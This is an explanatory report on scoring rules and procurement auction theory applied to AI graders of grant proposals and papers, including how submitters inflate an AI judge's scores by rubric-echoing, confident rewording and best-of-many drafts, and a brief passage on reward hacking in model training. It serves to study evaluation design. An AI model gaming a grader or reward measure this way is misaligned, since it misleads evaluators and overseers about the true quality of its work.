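# Designing evaluation rules that stay informative when submitters optimize against an AI grader

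## AI graders, submitters and scoring rules

An AI grader, or "LLM judge" in the technical literature, is a language model that reads a piece of work and returns a score, or a preference between two pieces. Developers use AI graders to evaluate and train other models, researchers have tried them on summaries and peer reviews, and research funders have begun to use them on grant applications. People who gain from a high score have a reason to find out what raises it. The design problem is to choose rules that make their efforts lead to better work, or at least keep the better work recognisable.

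In June 2026 CRANE (2026), a publicly funded British network for cyber security research, offered about £580,000 for pilot projects. Applicants could use AI tools to write their proposals, and the network could use them in its initial assessment. The call listed seven criteria, including research quality and novelty, deliverability, and value for money. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the proposals before any human read them. Academics objected, and ten days later the network agreed to redo the review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

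An applicant with a week to spare could paste the seven criteria and her draft into a commercial chatbot, ask for a score on each criterion, edit the draft and ask again. The chatbot may not be the network's tool, but it could easily be a similar model. The call's rules allowed this use, with a reminder about confidentiality.

She is a *submitter*, someone who receives a score and gains from a high one. Submitters can also be bidders, model developers, or models in training. The network is the *evaluator*, the party that sets the rule and wants to learn or obtain *true quality*, here the worth of the research a project would produce. The grader returns only *measured quality*, an estimate of true quality. A *scoring rule* is the announced formula that turns measured quality, and the price if there is one, into a single number. CRANE announced only part of a scoring rule, since it published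 criteria without weights and left the treatment of price to the reviewers' sense of value for money.

Some funders prohibit AI grading altogether. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bars reviewers from asking an AI system for any assessment of a proposal's merit, even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer.

### How an AI grader produces a score

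The grader is a model plus a prompt. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) write the prompt as P = (T, C, [R], S), where T is a description of the task, C is the work to grade, R is an optional reference answer, and S is the rubric, which describes what earns each score. Their template tells the model to write feedback against the rubric and then give a whole-number score from 1 to 5. For a grant proposal, S would be the funder's criteria and R would usually be empty, because open research questions have no model answer. Exam questions and news summaries do have reference answers. Peer reviews have them in a looser sense, since a second reviewer's report on the same paper can serve as the reference. A reference gives the grader a basis for scoring that the submitter did not write.

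Instead of using absolute scores, the evaluator can also show the grader two submissions at a time and ask which is better. This avoids having to define what a score of 4 means. However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a grader's standards shift with the pair of answers it sees. They shifted substantially less when the grader first wrote an explicit rubric and then applied it to every pair of answers to the same question.

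Scores also depend on details that no funder would think to announce. In a test on 54 code repositories, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) had the grader give its rationale before its score instead of after. Exact agreement with human experts rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, with the rubric unchanged. Li and colleagues shuffled the lines of the rubric and replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. They measured the rank correlation between the grader's scores and trusted scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o's correlations barely changed, and listing the scores from high to low slightly improved its agreement with humans on one benchmark, from 0.57 to 0.59. The much smaller Qwen3-8B was less stable. On another benchmark, where GPT-4.1 supplied the trusted scores, shuffling the rubric lowered its correlation from 0.66 to 0.51.

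So a published rubric does not fully determine the scoring rule. The applicant, using her own prompt and chatbot, is querying a grader similar to the real one, and how much she gains depends on how similar the two are.

### Three responses to a rule

She can improve true quality. If the chatbot points out that the project fails when one partner withholds its data, she can find a second source.

She can also *inflate* the score, which means raising measured quality without raising true quality, for example by echoing the wording of each criterion or by stating the same claims with more confidence. The *inflation cost* is the time, money or risk it takes her to inflate the score by a given amount. Language models have made some kinds of inflation very easy. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) includes a prompt for generating a batch of rewritten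 abstracts, aimed at a higher review score, with the paper's content held fixed. Whether a change counts as improvement or inflation depends on what the evaluator wants. A clearer abstract is a real improvement if clarity is part of the goal, but it is inflation if the evaluator cares only about the research.

She can also write many drafts and submit the one her chatbot scores highest. Suppose she has ten drafts of equal true quality, and the real grader's errors vary from draft to draft along a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. If she could see the real grader's scores, choosing the highest would gain her 1.54 standard deviations on average, or about 0.77 points on a five-point scale. She sees only her chatbot's scores. If the chatbot's errors have the same spread as the grader's and a correlation of *r* with them, her average gain is *r* times as large, which is about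 0.38 points when *r* is 0.5 and nothing when the errors are unrelated. This method therefore works against a grader with stable errors that other models share, but not against one whose errors are purely random from run to run, though such a grader is still noisy.

When an applicant submits the top-scoring of several drafts, the gain is part real improvement and part luck, in the ratio τ² to *r*σ², where τ² is the variance in the drafts' true quality and σ² is the variance of the errors. Ten different project ideas may differ a lot in quality, so choosing among them can bring real improvement, but ten rewordings of one idea hardly differ, so nearly all of the gain is luck. CRANE let each member lead only one proposal, which limits entries but not private drafts.

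Model training is a similar process on a far larger scale. It generates many outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model towards those that scored well, whether through quality, inflation or luck. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a trained model earns a high reward by exploiting the measure instead of doing the task.

### Why agreement with human ratings is not enough

The usual check on an AI grader is to run it on past submissions and compare its scores with the ones people gave. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) did this for 2,267 recent British grant applications. The best model's averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with the funding panels' averages. These correlations are weak, but the reviewers also agreed weakly with one another. Their correlation with each other was 0.24, compared with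 0.19 between the model and individual reviewers. Panel members agreed with one another more, at 0.38. UKRI, the British funding body that supports the cyber security network, plans a similar trial that will compare AI conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made.

These are sensible first tests, and there is little reason to use a grader that fails them. For design purposes, though, a score is *informative* if the evaluator can still infer true quality from it after submitters have responded to the rule. The tests can't show this because they use old applications, which people wrote for human reviewers.

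A small calculation shows how much the two properties can differ. If the score is true quality plus random error, each with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and true quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The table gives the correlation after the rule is announced and submitters inflate their scores, under different assumptions about who inflates.

| How submitters respond | Correlation of score with true quality |
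|---|---|
| Nobody inflates | 0.71 |
| Everyone inflates by the same amount | 0.71 |
| Inflation varies with standard deviation 1, unrelated to quality | 0.58 |
| Inflation varies with standard deviation 2, unrelated to quality | 0.41 |
| Weaker submitters inflate more, halving every gap in quality | 0.45 |
| Better submitters inflate more, widening every gap by half | 0.83 |

A retrospective test would give 0.71 in every row. Equal inflation wastes effort but doesn't change the ranking, at least until scores bunch at the top of the scale. The ranking gets worse when differences in inflation are unrelated to quality or run against it. In the last row, gaming improves the ranking because the submitters best able to inflate their scores are also the ones the evaluator is looking for. The effect of gaming therefore depends on who can inflate their scores most easily, which historical agreement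 doesn't measure.

Good prose in grant applications may once have belonged near that last row. If careful researchers also tend to write careful proposals, polish gives reviewers some information about the research. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, argue that polish becomes less informative as applicants use AI, and that panels may respond by relying more on preliminary data, established collaborations and evidence that applicants have delivered before. Those are harder to produce quickly, but they are not obviously closer to true quality, since they partly reflect who received money before. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of Dutch research funding by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, which compared early-career applicants who had nearly identical review scores but fell just above or just below a funding cutoff. Over the next eight years, those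 just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below, and the research that the first grant made possible did not appear to explain the gap.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, name the two properties separately. A measure has *statistical alignment* if it correlates with human ratings on ordinary text. It has *strategic alignment* if removing relevant information lowers the score and rewriting the text without adding any does not raise it. In their tests, AI graders correlated better with human ratings than any other method did, but rewriting that added no information significantly raised their scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the model. *Review Arcade* (2026) found a similar combination in reviews of scientific papers. AI graders agreed with humans about as well as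 humans agreed with each other, yet automated superficial edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers. A higher score after rewriting does not by itself make a score uninformative, as the table's second row shows, but when only 36% of papers gain, the uneven increases reorder the ranking.

Geraint Rees warned in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that if AI agents both write and review applications, the system will end up measuring "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded". A retrospective test could not detect this problem, because it treats past funding decisions as the correct answers.

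### Terms from game theory, and two meanings of "scoring rule"

Economists use a few standard ideas to predict how submitters will respond. *Private information* is what one party knows and another does not, such as how shaky our applicant's pilot data are, which she knows and the funder doesn't. A *dominant strategy* is one that is best for a party whatever the others do. If polishing takes no effort or money and always raises the score, it is dominant. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own strategy. In the polishing example, the equilibrium is that everyone polishes and the funder, expecting this, discounts polish.

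*Commitment* is the evaluator's ability to keep to an announced rule even when another would look better once the submissions are in. It matters because submitters respond to the rule they expect, which may differ from the announced one. The cyber security network had rather little commitment, since it kept discretion over final funding decisions in its call and changed its review procedure after the proposals had arrived. The change may well have been right for the applicants the AI tool had rejected, but future applicants now have less reason to trust that an announced procedure will be followed.

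"Scoring rule" means different things in auctions and forecasting. In an auction, it is the formula that ranks offers, such as quality points minus price. The highest-scoring bidder wins and delivers either its own offer (a first-score auction) or just enough to match the runner-up's score (a second-score auction). In forecasting, a *proper scoring rule* is a payment for predictions under which reporting one's true belief maximises the expected payment. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *p* of rain and receives 1 − (1 − *p*)² if it rains and 1 − *p*² if it stays dry. If she believes the chance is *b*, her expected payment is 1 − *b*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *b*)*p*². Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*b* − *p*), so the best report is *p* = *b*.

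That guarantee does not carry over to proposals, because it depends on an outcome that everyone eventually observes, and a funder choosing among proposals has no such outcome to score them against. Despite their paper's title, Xu and colleagues distinguish proper scoring rules from measures that score a text against a reference. In the rest of this report, "scoring rule" has the auction meaning unless preceded by "proper".

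### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory derives what follows from stated assumptions. The correlations in the table are certain given the spreads behind them, but they don't show what the spreads are in a real competition. Experiments isolate causes. If a researcher rewrites a text, holds its content and the grader fixed, and the score goes up, the rewriting caused the increase. But an experiment shows only how the grader responds to the rewrites the researcher chose. Xu and colleagues used a fixed set, and they point out that a model optimised against a measure may discover tricks outside it.

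Field records show how people behave when money or careers depend on the score, a pressure no laboratory fully reproduces, but they seldom show true quality. When the cyber security network reassesses its rejected proposals, it will learn whether human reviewers disagree with the AI tool, but not which of the projects it turns down would have worked, because nobody will have funded them.

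## Scoring auctions when quality is measured correctly

The theory of scoring rules comes from procurement, where a buyer cares about quality as well as price. American highway authorities use a simple version called "A+B bidding". Each contractor offers a price and a number of days to finish the work, the authority adds a fixed charge for every day of disruption to drivers, and the lowest total wins. By 2003, 38 states were using it for large projects where time was critical (Asker and Cantillon, 2008, *Properties of scoring auctions*). Anyone can count days, so measured quality equals true quality and a contractor cannot inflate its score.

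### Che's model

Yeon-Koo Che set out the standard model in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993). The evaluator is a buyer who needs one contract fulfilled and gets a payoff of V(*q*) − *p* from quality *q* at price *p*. The submitters are *n* firms. Delivering quality *q* costs a firm c(*q*, θ), where θ is an efficiency parameter that only the firm knows. A higher θ raises both the total cost and the cost of each extra unit of quality. Each θ is an independent draw from a commonly known distribution F with density f.

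The buyer announces a scoring rule S = s(*q*) − *p*, each firm offers a quality *q* and a price *p*, and the highest score wins. The buyer chooses the function s, which need not equal V.

Suppose a firm has decided to reach a score of *t*. It must then charge *p* = s(*q*) − *t*, so winning would earn it s(*q*) − c(*q*, θ) − *t*. Since *t* doesn't depend on *q*, the quality that maximises s(*q*) − c(*q*, θ) is the most profitable for every target. A firm that wants a better chance of winning should therefore cut its price without changing its quality.

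The maximum, *k*, is the firm's *pseudo-value*, the highest score it could offer without making a loss. (Che called it "productive potential".) If the firm wins and has to deliver a score of *t*, it earns *k* − *t*, the same profit as a bidder who pays *t* for an object worth *k*. The two-dimensional offer therefore reduces to a one-dimensional bid, and the results on ordinary auctions apply.

### How firms bid

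In a second-score auction, the winner can deliver any combination of quality and price that matches the runner-up's score. Bidding its pseudo-value, *k*, is then a dominant strategy for a firm. If the best rival score is *r*, a winning firm earns *k* − *r* whatever it bid, so its bid only affects whether it wins. Bidding above *k* makes a difference only when *r* lies between *k* and the bid, and then the firm wins at a loss. Bidding below *k* can only lose the firm a contract that would have been profitable.

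Under the rule S = *q* − *p*, a firm with cost θ*q*²/2 maximises *q* − θ*q*²/2, which gives a quality of 1/θ and a pseudo-value of 1/(2θ). A firm with θ = 1 offers quality 1 and has a pseudo-value of 0.5, while a firm with θ = 2 offers quality 0.5 and has a pseudo-value of 0.25. If they compete, the more efficient firm wins and has to match a score of 0.25. It delivers quality 1 at a price of 0.75 and a cost of 0.5, so it earns 0.25. It could match the score with quality 0.5 at a price of 0.25, but then it would earn only 0.125.

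In a first-score auction the winner delivers its own offer, so a firm that bids its full pseudo-value earns nothing. Firms hold back. In equilibrium each one bids the score it would expect from its strongest rival if all its rivals were weaker than itself. Nishimura (2012), in *Optimal Design of Scoring Auction with Multidimensional Quality*, writes this as a price:

p(θ) = c(q(θ), θ) + ∫ ∂c/∂θ(q(z), z) · [(1 − F(z)) / (1 − F(θ))]ⁿ⁻¹ dz

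The integral is the firm's markup over cost. It runs over every type *z* less efficient than θ, up to the least efficient type that could win. The bracketed term is the chance that all rivals are less efficient than *z*, given that they are all less efficient than θ.

With two firms and θ equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, a firm with θ = 1 asks for 0.653 and earns 0.153. In the second-score auction, the same firm would earn 0.25 against a rival with θ = 2 and almost nothing against a rival nearly as efficient as itself. Averaged over all possible rivals, it would also earn 0.153. The buyer does equally well on average in both formats.

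The two formats require different amounts of guesswork from firms, though. Feffer (2024), in *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs*, points out that public procurement auctions almost always pay winners what they bid, and that firms often hire market researchers and auction consultants to help them bid. Under Che's rule, this guesswork affects only the price. Nishimura shows that an offer with the profit-maximising quality weakly dominates any offer with the same score and a different quality. This is the model's best feature for an evaluator who mostly cares about quality, because the quality offered doesn't depend on what submitters believe about each other or on how many submitters there are.

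The feature disappears if price does not enter the score linearly. Most public contracts in Japan go to the bidder with the lowest ratio of price to quality. *Beyond Quasilinearity* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a firm bidding under such a rule raises quality until the marginal cost equals its target ratio. The firm therefore offers more quality when competition is weak, because a higher ratio can win. The first-score and second-score formats also stop being equivalent, and the second-score auction gives the buyer a lower expected price per unit of quality.

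### Why the best rule undervalues quality

Setting s = V scores quality at exactly what it is worth to the buyer. Firms then maximise V(*q*) − c(*q*, θ), so every firm offers the efficient quality. But Che showed that the buyer can do better for itself by rewarding quality less.

The reason is that an efficient firm profits from its cost advantage over the weaker firms it has to beat, and the markup formula measures that advantage at the quality the weaker firms offer. In the example, a small difference in θ is worth *q*²/2 per unit, so the advantage grows with the weaker firms' quality. Economists call this profit an *information rent*, because the firm could not earn it if the buyer knew its costs. A rule that leads weak firms to offer less quality leaves the buyer worse off when a weak firm wins, but it also forces strong firms to accept lower prices.

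The optimal rule balances these two effects. In the notation of Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2024), in *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design*, who extend Che's model, its slope with winner-paid costs only is

s′(q) = V′(q) − ∂²c/∂q∂θ · F(θ)/f(θ)

where θ is the type that ends up offering quality *q*. F(θ) is the share of firms more efficient than θ, all of whom earn more when type θ offers more quality. The density f(θ) reflects how often the buyer will meet type θ itself and suffer from its lower quality. No firm is more efficient than the best type, so F is zero there and the best type's quality is undistorted.

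In the running example, with V(*q*) = *q* and θ spread evenly between 1 and 2, the slope is (1 + *q*)/2. The optimal rule is therefore S = *q*/2 + *q*²/4 − *p*, and a firm offers quality 1/(2θ − 1) instead of 1/θ. The table compares the two rules when two firms compete.

| | S = *q* − *p* | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quality offered when θ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality offered when θ = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
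| Quality offered when θ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Buyer's expected payoff | 0.307 | 0.324 |
| Firms' expected profit, combined | 0.079 | 0.049 |
| Total | 0.386 | 0.373 |

If the firms with θ = 1 and θ = 2 meet again in a second-score auction under the optimal rule, the winner still delivers quality 1, but its price falls from 0.75 to 0.67 because the loser has become a weaker competitor on a scale that matters less to the winner.

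The buyer gains less than 6% on average, which seems modest given that it has to know the cost function and the distribution of θ to design the rule. The recommended discount on quality can be much larger than in this example. Andreyanov and colleagues derive a closed form for the optimal rule for one family of costs and distributions. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and costs are proportional to θ, the best rule is V(*q*)/2 − *p*, so the buyer should count quality at half its value. The optimal rule does not change with the number of firms as long as only the winner pays for quality.

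### Why the buyer must keep its word

Once the offers are in, the buyer has a reason to abandon this rule. Suppose a firm with θ = 1.5 wins with quality 0.5. Raising the quality to 0.67 would be worth 0.167 to the buyer and would cost the firm 0.146, so both would gain from a side deal at a price between those amounts. The buyer might also prefer a rival offer with higher quality but a lower official score.

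Firms that expect the buyer to take the offer it likes best will ignore the announced rule and bid as though it were V(*q*) − *p*. Quality then returns to 1/θ and the buyer's expected payoff falls back to 0.307, so the buyer would be better off bound to the announced rule. A rule that matches the buyer's true preferences needs no such commitment in a first-score auction, because the highest-scoring offer is also the one the buyer wants.

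Asker and Cantillon think public buyers can usually commit to a scoring rule, because the call for tenders is legally binding. Private buyers could sign a contract with the bidders beforehand and have a third party audit it, or rely on their reputation if they buy often. CRANE, the cyber security network, kept discretion over its final funding decisions, so it would have had trouble persuading applicants that it would give research quality less weight than its own preferences implied.

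### Firms that differ in several ways

A single θ is a strong simplification. One contractor may have cheap materials and another may find it easy to speed up a job, so neither is more efficient overall. Asker and Cantillon show that a single pseudo-value still summarizes each firm when costs differ in several ways. Under the rule S = *q* − *p*, a firm with θ = 1 and a fixed cost of 0.25 offers quality 1 and has a pseudo-value of 0.25. A firm with θ = 2 and no fixed cost offers quality 0.5 and has the same pseudo-value. The two firms therefore have the same chance of winning and the same expected profit, even though they offer different quality. The result requires a score that is linear in price and private costs that are independent across firms.

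They also compare scoring auctions with what they call a beauty contest, in which the buyer tells suppliers that it cares about more than price but not how much. CRANE's call, which listed criteria without weights, was similar. In a sealed second-price format, the buyer does strictly worse in a beauty contest than in a scoring auction that uses its true preferences, because suppliers have to guess those preferences and sometimes offer the wrong quality. In an open ascending auction, the buyer does equally well either way, but only if suppliers are willing to revise their offers many times. So when quality is measured correctly, the buyer gains nothing by hiding the weights in either format.

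The advice to undervalue quality is less robust. Asker and Cantillon (2010), in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, worked out the best procedure for firms whose fixed cost and marginal cost of quality can each be high or low. It still lowers the quality that firms with high marginal costs provide, but it often changes some types' chances of winning too, sometimes in favour of those same firms. Overall, it has no systematic bias against quality. The procedure depends on the number of firms, and in most cases no simple auction can reproduce it.

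A well-chosen scoring auction still comes close to the best procedure. The best procedure gives the buyer a higher payoff than an efficient auction does, and Asker and Cantillon computed how much of that gain the best scoring auction captures. Across 19 distributions of costs, the average share ranged from 60% to 98%. The share fell below 20% at some parameter values, mainly when firms with low fixed costs tended to have high marginal costs. A crude rule that scored quality at 95% of its true value captured about 60% of the available gain in the cases where it changed who won. A buyer who can't estimate cost distributions might reasonably use a rule like that.

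Quality can also have several dimensions, and most authorities score each criterion separately and add up the results. Nishimura's analysis implies that this works best when the attributes are complements in production, meaning that more of one makes the other cheaper to provide. Attributes that compete for the same resources are better scored together. Novelty and deliverability probably compete in a research proposal, since a novel project is harder to deliver on time, which is an argument against scoring them separately.

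A different problem arises when firms' costs are correlated. Suppose every firm's costs depend partly on how hard the job is, and each firm has only its own estimate of that. The best quality to ask for then depends on all the estimates, which no firm knows when it makes its offer. *The design of multidimensional auctions* (Branco, 1997) shows that the buyer needs two stages to reach the optimal outcome, first selecting a firm and then bargaining with it to readjust the quality. Such renegotiation would undermine Che's rule but is part of the optimal design here, so a buyer has to know whether costs are correlated before it promises never to reopen an offer.

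### What the results assume

Besides independence and commitment, Che's results depend on three assumptions about quality. They fit a road contract fairly well and other submissions less well.

| Assumption | Road contract scored on days | Grant proposal | Finished paper or essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer observes quality without error | Yes | No | No |
| The winner delivers the quality it promised | Yes, if the contract penalises delay | Uncertain | Yes, because the submission is the product |
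| Only the winner pays for quality | Mostly | For the research, but not for the proposal | No |

For some purchases, a buyer can measure quality before it commits. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) describes a second-score auction for data and argues that known quality is a natural assumption when the buyer can benchmark suppliers on public test tasks. The format is hard to extend to cases where the buyer must rely on suppliers' own reports of quality, because a single score typically cannot capture all the relevant incentives.

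Even with a finished paper, an evaluator cannot tell from the text whether the data were reported honestly or whether the result will hold up. An AI grader can only estimate both.

Delivery is a risk with a proposal but not with a paper or essay, because the evaluator receives exactly what it scored. When delivery is uncertain, the contract has to address part of the risk. In the design of Chen, Xu and Whinston (2010), each supplier bids a cost and a penalty it will pay if the project fails to meet the requirements. A supplier that expects to succeed can afford to offer a large penalty, so the bid reveals something about its chances. Huang, Liu and colleagues similarly combine a scoring auction with payment based on performance. Both schemes need a result that the buyer can check later.

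A contractor hires the extra crew only after winning the contract, but an author researches and writes before anyone grades the work, and loses that time if rejected. Quality and price are then no longer separate, because a firm that has to pay for quality in advance will consider its chance of winning before deciding how much to invest.

The effect can be large. In the running example, suppose every firm pays the cost θ*q*²/2 whether it wins or not, and the rule is S = *q* − *p*. Each firm then offers quality equal to its chance of winning divided by θ, instead of 1/θ. With two firms, a firm with θ = 1.5 wins half the time and offers 0.33, down from 0.67. With five firms, it wins one time in sixteen and offers about 0.04. A firm with θ = 1 is sure to win and still offers 1. Adding competitors therefore discourages average submitters from doing good work but doesn't change what the very best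 submit.

The buyer should respond by changing the rule. Andreyanov and colleagues find that the optimal quality for any given type of firm falls as the number of firms rises, whereas the optimal weight on quality can rise or fall, depending on which costs differ more between firms. If the firms' private information matters little, the buyer does best to choose one firm in advance and spare the others the expense. A journal or school could hardly do that, because it asks for submissions largely to find out who does good work. Authors can at least reuse their work by sending a rejected paper elsewhere, which in this model has the same effect as lowering the cost of quality, but students usually can't reuse an essay written for one course.

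Most papers and essays also have no price. The author competes for a fixed reward, such as publication or a grade, and can't make up for weaker work by asking for less. In Che's auction, a firm stops adding quality when cutting its price becomes the cheaper way to gain a point, but an author can raise the score only by changing the submission.

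## Scoring auctions when the quality score can be wrong or inflated

Che's model assumes that the buyer can measure the quality of an offer without error. In practice, a score can be wrong because a reviewer misjudged the work or because the bidder inflated the score. These problems need different remedies, and an auction format that works well despite honest mistakes may be more vulnerable to manipulation.

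### Errors that no bidder controls

Sano and Tsuruoka (2026), in *Uncertain Quality Evaluation in Procurement Auctions*, take Che's model with two firms and let the buyer see *q* + ε instead of true quality *q*, where ε is a random error. The score is measured quality minus price, but the buyer's payoff depends on true quality, which it discovers after delivery. Firms can't influence ε, so each still offers the quality that maximises quality minus cost. Errors change only the prices and which firm wins. Let *v* be a firm's pseudo-value.

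In the second-score auction, bidding *v* remains a dominant strategy. The winner keeps the quality it offered, and its price adjusts until its measured score equals the runner-up's. Suppose a firm with *v* = 0.8 bids 0.8 and its rival's measured score is 0.5. If the buyer overrates the firm by 0.2, it wins and earns 0.5. If the buyer underrates it by 0.2, it wins and earns 0.1. If the buyer underrates it by 0.4, it loses, but winning would have cost it 0.1. A truthful bid therefore wins exactly when winning is profitable, for any distribution of errors and any number of bidders.

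In a first-score auction, firms have to take the errors into account. Suppose the difference between the two firms' errors is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width 1/β, so that a higher β means a more precise evaluation. A firm that bids *s* against a rival's bid of *s*₂ then wins with probability ½ + β(*s* − *s*₂), and it chooses *s* to maximise

(½ + β(s − E[s₂])) · (v − s)

Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that both firms follow the same strategy, gives

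s = ½(v + μ − 1/β)

where μ is the average pseudo-value. The formula requires β times the range of *v* to be at most 1, which means that even the weakest firm has some chance against the strongest. It therefore describes a noisy evaluation and not a nearly exact one.

If *v* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 1, a firm with *v* = 0.8 bids 0.15, compared with 0.4 if there were no errors and 0.8 in the second-score auction. Errors make a price cut less likely to decide the contest, so the firm keeps its price high. It wins 65% of the time instead of 80% but earns 0.65 per win instead of 0.40, so its expected profit rises. Even a firm with *v* = 0 wins a quarter of the time, at a price 0.25 above what its quality is worth to the buyer.

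| | First-score, no errors | First-score, with errors | Second-score, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid of a firm with *v* = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Chance that the better firm wins | 100% | 67% | 79% |
| Buyer's average payoff | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The better firm wins less often in the first-score auction because bids are closer together. A gap of 0.2 between two pseudo-values becomes a gap of 0.1 between bids, which a smaller error can overturn. The buyer's payoff of 0.04 is low partly because the model has no minimum score to exclude the worst offers. Sano and Tsuruoka prove that the second-score format is better for the buyer under somewhat broader conditions than these, but they know of no public authority that uses it. One practical obstacle may be that overrating the winner raises the price it receives.

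### How much reviewers disagree

Human reviewers can disagree widely about the same bid. In *Strategic Design under Uncertain Evaluations*, Takahashi (2015) collected records of 110 auctions that the Florida Department of Transportation held between 2000 and 2011 for projects such as bridges. Each firm submitted a price and a design. Three to six reviewers scored each design independently, and the firm with the lowest price per point of average score won. On one bridge project, one reviewer gave a design 92 points out of 100 and another gave it 68.

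That was one of the wider spreads. Sano and Tsuruoka report that disagreement between reviewers of the same bid made up about half of the variation in scores across the whole dataset. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a reviewer who is strict with everyone doesn't change the ranking. Averaging the reviewers' scores removes part of the rest.

*Strategic design under uncertain evaluations* (Takahashi, 2018), the published version of the study, estimates how firms respond to uncertain evaluations. The uncertainty raises the expected price of quality, mostly because firms bid differently. Errors that change the ranking account for only a small share of the effect. So an evaluator who only checks how often grading errors lead to the wrong winner would miss most of their effect on price.

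In Takahashi's simulations, firms also offer higher quality as the noise increases, whereas quality stays constant in Sano and Tsuruoka's model. Sano and Tsuruoka attribute the difference to Florida's price-per-point rule, under which firms raise both price and quality when competition weakens.

Takahashi proposes that firms bid a price per point of design score, so that the reviewers' errors can't affect the ranking. This looks attractive when the errors are purely random. But if the winner then receives its price for every point the reviewers award, it has a strong reason to get more points by any means.

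Florida's bidders had little opportunity to do that. Most reviewers appeared only once in a decade, so firms couldn't learn a reviewer's tastes from past scores. But a single AI grader can score every submission, and bidders can practise on a similar model. Some of the grader's errors will be predictable, and a bidder can spend money to trigger the ones that raise its score.

### When bidders can buy the error

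A small invented model, not taken from the procurement literature, shows what happens then. The scoring rule is S = *a*(*q* + *m*) − *p*, where *q* is true quality, *m* is inflation, *a* is the weight on measured quality, and *p* is the price. Quality costs the firm θ*q*²/2 and inflation costs it *km*²/2, so inflation is easy for a firm with a low *k*. Only the winner pays these costs. The buyer's payoff is *q* − *p*.

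A firm aiming for a score of *t* must charge *p* = *a*(*q* + *m*) − *t*, so winning earns it

aq − θq²/2 + am − km²/2 − t

The firm's best choices are *q* = *a*/θ and *m* = *a*/*k*, which give a pseudo-value of *a*²/(2θ) + *a*²/(2*k*). Being good at inflation therefore makes a firm competitive in the same way as being good at the work.

The table compares two firms when *a* = 1.

| | Firm A (θ = 2, *k* = 0.5) | Firm B (θ = 1, *k* = 4) |
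|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Inflation | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Measured quality | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Pseudo-value | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Firm A wins although it delivers half the quality that firm B would. In a second-score auction it has to match a score of 0.625, so it charges 1.875. The buyer's gain is 0.625 according to the inflated score, but its true payoff is 0.5 − 1.875 = −1.375. If neither firm could inflate its score, B would win at a price of 0.75 and the buyer would gain 0.25.

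Truthful bidding gives no protection here. Both firms bid their true pseudo-values, but those pseudo-values include the profit they can make from inflation.

Reducing the weight on quality, *a*, limits the damage but doesn't change who wins. Both pseudo-values are proportional to *a*², so the firm with the larger value of 1/θ + 1/*k* always wins. That value is 2.5 for A and 1.25 for B. The buyer's payoff is *a*/2 − 1.875*a*², which is highest when *a* is about 0.13. At that weight the buyer gains 0.03 and receives very little quality. These results depend on the quadratic costs, and with other cost functions the weight can affect who wins.

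Reducing the weight works better when the firms are identical, because there is no wrong winner to choose. Competition then removes the firms' profits, and the buyer receives the total surplus:

a/θ − a²/(2θ) − a²/(2k)

This surplus is highest at *a* = *k*/(*k* + θ). The best weight is 0.8 if inflation is four times as costly as quality, and 0.5 if they cost the same. With equal costs and a weight of 1, the surplus is zero because production and inflation together cost as much as the quality is worth. Che's buyer undervalues quality to reduce the profits of efficient firms. There are no such profits here, so the only reason to lower the weight is to discourage spending on inflation. The calculation is different for an evaluator that pays no price.

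### When losers also bear the costs

Most submitters pay for polishing before they know whether they have won. In a first-score auction, a firm whose target score wins with probability *P* values each extra point at *P* times its full worth, but it counts in full any cost it must pay even if it loses. This changes how much quality and inflation the firm chooses.

| Who pays | Quality | Inflation | Inflation per unit of quality |
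|---|---|---|---|
| The winner pays for both | *a*/θ | *a*/*k* | θ/*k* |
| Everyone pays for both | *aP*/θ | *aP*/*k* | θ/*k* |
| The winner pays for quality, everyone pays for inflation | *a*/θ | *aP*/*k* | *P*θ/*k* |
| Everyone pays for quality, the winner pays for inflation | *aP*/θ | *a*/*k* | θ/(*Pk*) |

A bid for a research contract is close to the case in the third row. The firm polishes its proposal before the award but does the research only if it wins. Stronger competition lowers *P*, which discourages polishing without reducing the quality the firm offers.

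The fourth row could describe finished work if only winning submissions receive close scrutiny and the main cost of inflation is the risk of exposure. Every submitter has done the research, but only the winner risks being caught. With *P* = 1/5, inflation per unit of quality is five times as high as when both costs fall only on the winner. Adding competitors would then make the work worse and the scores more misleading, so an evaluator should find out which costs the losers bear before inviting more submissions.

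Andreyanov and colleagues study a buyer who measures quality correctly. They find that with two firms, the best procedure can combine a score ceiling, above which a bid does not count, with a payment from one favoured firm to the buyer. This is meant to keep the firms from duplicating too much investment. A ceiling would presumably also limit spending on inflating quality scores, though their analysis doesn't cover this.

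### When the evaluator's favour is for sale

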